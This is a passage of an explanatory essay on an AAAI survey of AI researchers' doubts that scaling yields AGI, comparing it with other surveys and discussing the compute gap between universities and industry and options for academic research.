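According to The Decoder's summary, the panel itself doubted current systems because they struggle to plan far ahead, can't keep learning after training, lack anything like a person's memory of particular events, and are weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. The Decoder also reports that researchers have no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. Respondents who answered "unlikely" may therefore have meant quite different things by AGI.

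### The argument over scaling

Stuart Russell thought the survey confirmed his existing view. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. He thought companies kept scaling because they had spent too much to admit a mistake while they still had investors to repay.

Russell also thinks that the large feedforward circuits trained by current methods, in which information passes from input to output through a fixed number of stages, represent many concepts poorly. A circuit can approximate these concepts only by becoming enormous, almost a table of stored answers, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. His example is Go, where ordinary players can beat "superhuman" programs by finding those gaps.

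An LLM that writes out its reasoning partly avoids this limit. It runs the circuit again for each new piece of text and can use what it has already written, so the amount of computation is no longer fixed. It may still have gaps in what it has learned, which is the part of Russell's argument that the Go example supports.

Leaders of AI companies were more hopeful, but they didn't all agree. TechSpot quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the industry could "just keep scaling up", although he hinted that the easy gains were over. Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those suggesting that scaling could bring AGI within reach. By January 2026 Hassabis sounded closer to the survey's majority, telling an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural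 networks, went further and said LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence.

Models have kept improving since 2025, contrary to one part of the sceptics' case. That year, Live Science described benchmark scores as reaching a plateau, and TechSpot said much the same about the best models' performance. By September 2026, the best models scored so close to the top of GPQA Diamond that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its overall index. In October, Axiom's agents finished formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

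Progress didn't stall, but whether the 76% were wrong depends on what they meant by "current AI approaches". If the phrase covers neural networks trained on large amounts of data, with whatever improvements developers add, the results of 2026 are strong evidence against their view. If it means building larger versions of the models of early 2025, the results are weak evidence either way, because they don't show how much of the improvement came from size, and Axiom's agents also relied on Lean, which isn't a neural network. Even in 2025, people disagreed about what counted as scaling. TechSpot listed letting a model "think" for longer as an alternative to scaling, but this also uses more compute, and many developers consider it another form of scaling.

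A further complication is that AI may do AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes a feedback loop that many leading researchers expect, in which AI automates the work of improving AI. If a scaled-up LLM discovered a completely different method that produced AGI, both sides could claim to have been right.

The survey answer is even harder to test because it has no date. Someone who expected scaling to produce AGI in fifty years might or might not have chosen the same answer as someone who expected it never to do so. AGI hadn't arrived by December 2026 on any definition that includes doing an ordinary job unaided, as Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest, but the respondents never said when it should arrive.

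### What larger surveys add

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a much clearer design, run by a team at University College London. The team started from 43,325 papers posted online in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in June 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 people working in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China.

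This survey is large but still subject to self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, but they analysed the answers of only 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The questionnaire was also only in English. Its advantage over AAAI's survey is that readers know who could have answered and how many didn't.

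In the London sample, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% did neither. This is compatible with AAAI's 76%, since a researcher can expect AGI to arrive eventually through a method nobody has found yet. The London team didn't define AGI either. Hype was the main concern of 10% of those who disagreed that AGI was inevitable, compared with 2% of those who agreed. If AAAI's respondents were similar, their answers on hype and AGI may partly reflect the same attitude.

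O'Donovan and colleagues would rather ask researchers about their attitudes than ask them for forecasts. They criticise the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities of outcomes such as human extinction, because they think it treated respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. That is a fair reason not to take the numbers at face value. But a forecast with a date and a probability can at least be scored for accuracy later, whereas AAAI asked for a prediction about scaling without either.

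Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people by patterns in their answers. The survey had a response rate of 8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues call it more robust than the others they review. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. AAAI's survey made respondents choose between acceptable risk and the pursuit of AGI, so they could not express that combination of views.

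The surveys' results are most alike on misinformation. Among AAAI's respondents on ethics and safety, 75% chose it, more than any other concern, and 58.75% chose privacy, which came second. When the London team gave researchers a list of possible harms, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three the British public had chosen in an earlier survey. But when the team asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, which O'Donovan and colleagues take as a corrective to the attention it receives. These percentages don't show how many researchers had either worry as a second concern, because the question asked for only one, whereas AAAI's respondents could choose several.

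## The compute gap and the advice for university research

Two-thirds of the respondents to AAAI's survey worked mainly in academia, which plays little part in building the most capable models. At the end of 2024, no university could build a frontier system to match industry's, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

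The report has chapters on hardware, the diversity of research approaches and the role of academia. In her introduction, Rossi connects hardware to the role of academia. She relates the move of researchers into companies to the practice of designing AI methods and chips together, which she considers more prominent now than at any time in the past three decades.

Conitzer and Russell discuss the compute gap in their chapter on ethics and safety. Academics are well suited to study the harm AI might do because they have no duty to shareholders, but the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop. Conitzer and Russell ask, without answering, whether academics need much larger compute budgets, whether partnerships with companies could fill the gap or would create too great a conflict of interest, and whether the problem is temporary because scale will start to matter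 less. Of the survey respondents on their topic, 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics.

People were discussing the division of labour between universities and companies before chatbots became popular. In 2021, AI100, the long-running study that grew out of AAAI's first presidential panel, described five years of "considerable debate" about it. Companies were already spending more on AI than academia and government combined.

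### How large the gap is

Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for the Computing Community Consortium. These figures are good evidence about who builds large models, but they depend on a judgment about which models are notable. They also leave out most of what universities produce, such as theorems, new training methods and studies showing that a benchmark is flawed. Academics may also have helped with some of the models that Epoch credited to others.

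Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They don't give the sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the exact numbers are. Still, four GPUs is very few compared with the 6,080 that Meta's AI Research SuperCluster had. A job that ran on all of them for one day would take four similar GPUs just over four years, even if the model fitted in their memory.

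A researcher may have only four GPUs at a university that owns hundreds. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a machine with 760 GPUs, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), but 190 people using it at once would get four each. The survey of high-performance computing (HPC) compares more than 50 leading American research institutions with national laboratories and companies. It puts annual growth in computing capacity at about 18% for universities, 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry.

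At those rates, universities' computing capacity doubles in about four years and industry's in about 14 months. A company with ten times as much capacity as a university would have nearly 80 times as much five years later. But Shu and colleagues count the machines companies use to run products as well as the ones they use for research, so the gap in research computing could be growing more slowly. They also leave out universities' small clusters and temporary cloud credits, which many academics use. They cover only the top universities, and the rest are probably worse off.

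The compute used to train notable models has grown much faster than any of these rates. Allen and Taufer say it has been doubling roughly every five months, which is more than fivefold a year. Training compute can grow faster than a company's total capacity because the company can give one model a larger share of its chips or train it for longer.

Stanford HAI estimates that companies have over 1,000 times as much compute as universities and produce models 50 times as large. The compute ratio depends heavily on the university. Shu and colleagues list the speeds of several university supercomputers in petaflops, or millions of billions of calculations per second. They also mention a Microsoft Azure cluster, the fastest cloud system in the world rankings as of 2024, which reached 560 petaflops.

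| University machine | Petaflops | How many times faster the Azure cluster was |
|---|---|---|
| Frontera (University of Texas at Austin) | 23.5 | 24 |
| HiPerGator AI (University of Florida) | 17.2 | 33 |
| Gautschi (Purdue University) | 10 | 56 |
| AiMOS (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) | 8 | 70 |
| Palmetto (Clemson University) | 0.397 | about 1,400 |

The ratios are rough because some speeds are theoretical maximums and others are test results. They also compare single machines, and a large cloud company owns many. But they show how much universities differ in computing power. Frontera, the fastest machine on any American campus, was faster than Clemson's by about the same factor as a 1,400-petaflop machine would be faster than Frontera.

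The gap's effect on research is harder to measure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that projects with more GPU power generally produced more advanced models and were more likely to lead to papers at top venues. (Foundation models are large models, including LLMs, that people adapt to many tasks.) More GPUs probably help, but strong groups can also get them more easily, so some of these groups would have published more anyway.

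### How chips and grants favour some methods

A shortage of GPUs matters less to researchers whose methods don't use them, but the available hardware puts those methods at a disadvantage. Computer Architecture Today, a publication for hardware researchers, describes what Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Today's AI chips are extremely good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. A SAT solver spends its time following chains of logical consequences and backing out of dead ends, so it gains much less from these chips.

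Neural networks were once out of favor, and university researchers worked on them for decades before GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, made large ones practical. This is the best argument for continuing to study unfashionable methods, since nobody can be sure which of them the next generation of chips will suit. But most of these methods may simply be worse, and finding out would require building hardware for them, which few universities can afford.

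Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI+HW 2035* that the research community has no coherent long-term plan for developing AI and hardware together. A shared plan could reduce duplicated work, but it could also make the hardware lottery worse if everybody designed chips for the methods that look best now. A good plan would therefore need to leave some money for hardware that suits other methods.

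Grants may narrow research in a similar way. Allen and Taufer suspect that universities hire staff and design courses around the few fields where large grants seem available, and that academics who need grants for promotion study what is fundable. They apply Goodhart's law to research income, as Myers had applied it to benchmarks, and suggest that the community investigate.

Mackworth's chapter contrasts embodied AI with two other approaches, one based on explicit representations of knowledge and one on neural networks that learn from scratch. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together. A robot can push a cup off a table, observe what happens and revise its model of what causes what. Mackworth thinks a body is enough for learning about causes in this way, though not strictly necessary.

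Unfashionable research can also take a lot of compute, however. Robots now learn by trial and error over very large numbers of attempts, many of them in simulation. AAAI's respondents also didn't support every alternative. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 72% thought robotics was useful or essential to it, but only 35% thought artificial evolution was a promising route to it.

### Public computing

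The most direct response to the gap is for governments to buy compute and share it. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Allen and Taufer say the centre is working out how a permanent resource will operate.

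Public compute can go to people whose employers would never buy a large machine, and companies cannot veto projects they find awkward. It is also the only usual proposal that gives academics more chips without making them dependent on the firms they study.

The main objection is scale. The $35 million is for setting up the centre, but even if all of it went on chips, it would be less than Texas A&M is spending on one machine. NSF has committed much more, $457 million over ten years, to its Leadership-Class Computing Facility at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Building the AI-Forward Research University*, an article from the consultancy BCG, Kothari, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the largest academic computing commitment in US history and compare it to a few weeks' spending by one of the biggest cloud companies. Shu and colleagues expected the facility's main computer, Horizon,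 to be about ten times as fast as Frontera.

Public money therefore won't let universities build frontier models. It could still make a great difference to a researcher who has four GPUs and needs 200 for a month, and a lot of good science requires compute in that range.

Shu and colleagues suggest that universities could get computing power more cheaply by sharing the cost of machines, linking their clusters and using idle GPUs. Ordinary training works poorly across campuses because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links are slow. Shu and colleagues see more promise in decentralised reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Machines in different places can make many of the attempts separately, so they have less data to exchange.

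A second objection is that shared machines mostly serve universities that are already strong. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71% of the users of America's shared academic computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This is surely due in part to the greater amount of research done there. NSF's ACCESS programme helps newcomers by approving small requests quickly and reserving competitive review for large ones. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, and its current NSF award is due to end in 2027.

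Research money has become more concentrated too. Allen and Taufer cite the Taulbee Survey of American computing departments, in which research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. At that rate, an average researcher would have needed more than five proposals to win a grant, up from about four.

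Short deadlines also favour universities with plenty of staff. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI research in science, with the first deadline about six weeks later. A university with grant writers and existing partners can respond in that time, but a lecturer teaching several courses probably can't. If NAIRR works the same way, it will narrow the gap between the best universities and industry but leave other universities further behind.

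### Working with companies

Partnerships give academics access to frontier models and to the engineers who build them, which public computing can't provide. They work best when both sides want the same answer. NVIDIA and Google helped the panel with its hardware chapter, and it is hard to see how anyone could write usefully about AI chips without such companies. Chen and colleagues likewise include university researchers and staff of IBM, AMD, OpenAI and the memory maker SK Hynix, all of whom would benefit from chips that use less energy.

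Conitzer and Russell worry about conflicts of interest, which are much more serious when the research could embarrass the corporate partner. If a university team finds that a company's model gives dangerous medical advice, a contract can protect the team's right to publish, but the company still decides whether to work with the team again. The team knows this when it chooses what to look for. Partnerships therefore suit efficiency research better than safety testing. Public money may do more good per dollar if it goes first to researchers whose results companies might not welcome.

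Companies also hire academics. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise to govern what AI companies build as those companies draw professors and students away from universities. One respondent to AAAI's survey complained that graduates "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

A researcher who joins a company might make its models safer and could later advise a government with first-hand knowledge. The loss from such moves is greatest in fields such as evaluation, where the public needs some experts who have never had a stake in the company.

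### Work that needs few GPUs

Universities could also stop competing on scale and choose questions that need little compute or that companies have little reason to study. The panel's calls for formal guarantees and a science of evaluation both qualify, at least in part. Evaluators don't have to train models. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, for example, have influenced how people judge frontier models without building any. Companies also test their own models, and OpenAI made the SimpleQA benchmark, but companies have less reason than outsiders to publish a test that makes their products look bad.

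Evaluation still costs money because someone has to pay for every answer a model gives, and testing an agent that works for hours costs far more than testing a chatbot on short factual questions. The 85% of academics without a cloud budget is therefore a more worrying figure than the four GPUs. A modest grant for model access might help these academics more than a share in a supercomputer.

Theory used to be the obvious choice for researchers without GPUs. That is less true now that companies such as Axiom use large numbers of AI agents to write proofs. But the Tsinghua-led team did similar work, so universities can compete in theory if they can pay to run the models. People also still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

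The strongest objection to low-compute research is that findings on small models may not carry over to frontier ones. A method that reduces hallucinations in a small model might do nothing for a large one that makes different mistakes. Some behaviour may not appear in small models at all. For example, researchers can't use a small model to study how models behave when they identify a prompt as a likely test if the small model never does so.

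Allen and Taufer reply that academics have often benefited from a lack of resources by developing ideas that later scale. Neural networks are the most important example. But people remember the ideas that scaled and forget the rest, so we can't judge from a list of successes how likely the next small-model result is to hold. Researchers can improve the odds by testing a method at several sizes. If its benefit stays the same or grows as size increases, the method is a good candidate for a larger test, which would be the best use of a few weeks on a public machine. If the benefit shrinks, they can avoid the expense of a larger test.

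University researchers can also study large models that companies have released for anyone to download. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, but the companies choose what to release and may withhold the training data.

Conitzer and Russell wonder whether scale will start to matter less, which would make all of this easier. The 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI weren't predicting that it will, since whatever method replaces the current ones could need just as much compute. The rapid growth of training runs doesn't suggest that scale is starting to matter less, either. More efficient methods wouldn't close the gap, because companies would use them too, but they would make any particular question cheaper to answer, so academics could do experiments that only companies can afford today.

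### Small groups or large teams

Other advice to universities differs most on how academics should organise their work. The Computing Community Consortium (2025) credited academia with unexpected breakthroughs, "sometimes with leaner teams than large industry labs", and with supplying people who have both technical and social skills. On this view, universities need money and time but can keep working much as they do now.

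Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* calls for a bigger change. It describes a "market failure of universities", which lack the compute, data and right balance of researchers and software engineers to train people to work on large models. It says students should learn by joining larger teams, and universities should use their freedom to put openness and ethics first.

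Large teams would make better use of a public supercomputer, and their students would be better prepared for jobs in industry. But a PhD student traditionally has to produce original work, and it is hard to identify one student's contribution when 40 people have trained one model. Large teams also need managers and permanent engineers, whom a university would have to pay between grants. Rich universities could do this most easily, and if funders came to expect large teams, a researcher with an unusual idea and four GPUs might have nowhere to apply for funding. Allen and Taufer suggest that a healthy field may need funding for projects of several sizes, which seems right, although they don't propose how to divide the money.

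These sources aren't fully independent of one another. CCC meant its report on possible futures to complement AAAI's, although it attributes the ideas to the authors alone, not to the researchers they consulted. Many of the people giving the advice also work at universities that would receive the money. Academics have a conflict of interest when they tell governments how much compute academics need, though a milder one than companies have when they pay for safety research. Funders could reduce the academics' conflict by asking applicants which experiment they can't do now, how many GPUs it would take and what they would learn if it failed.
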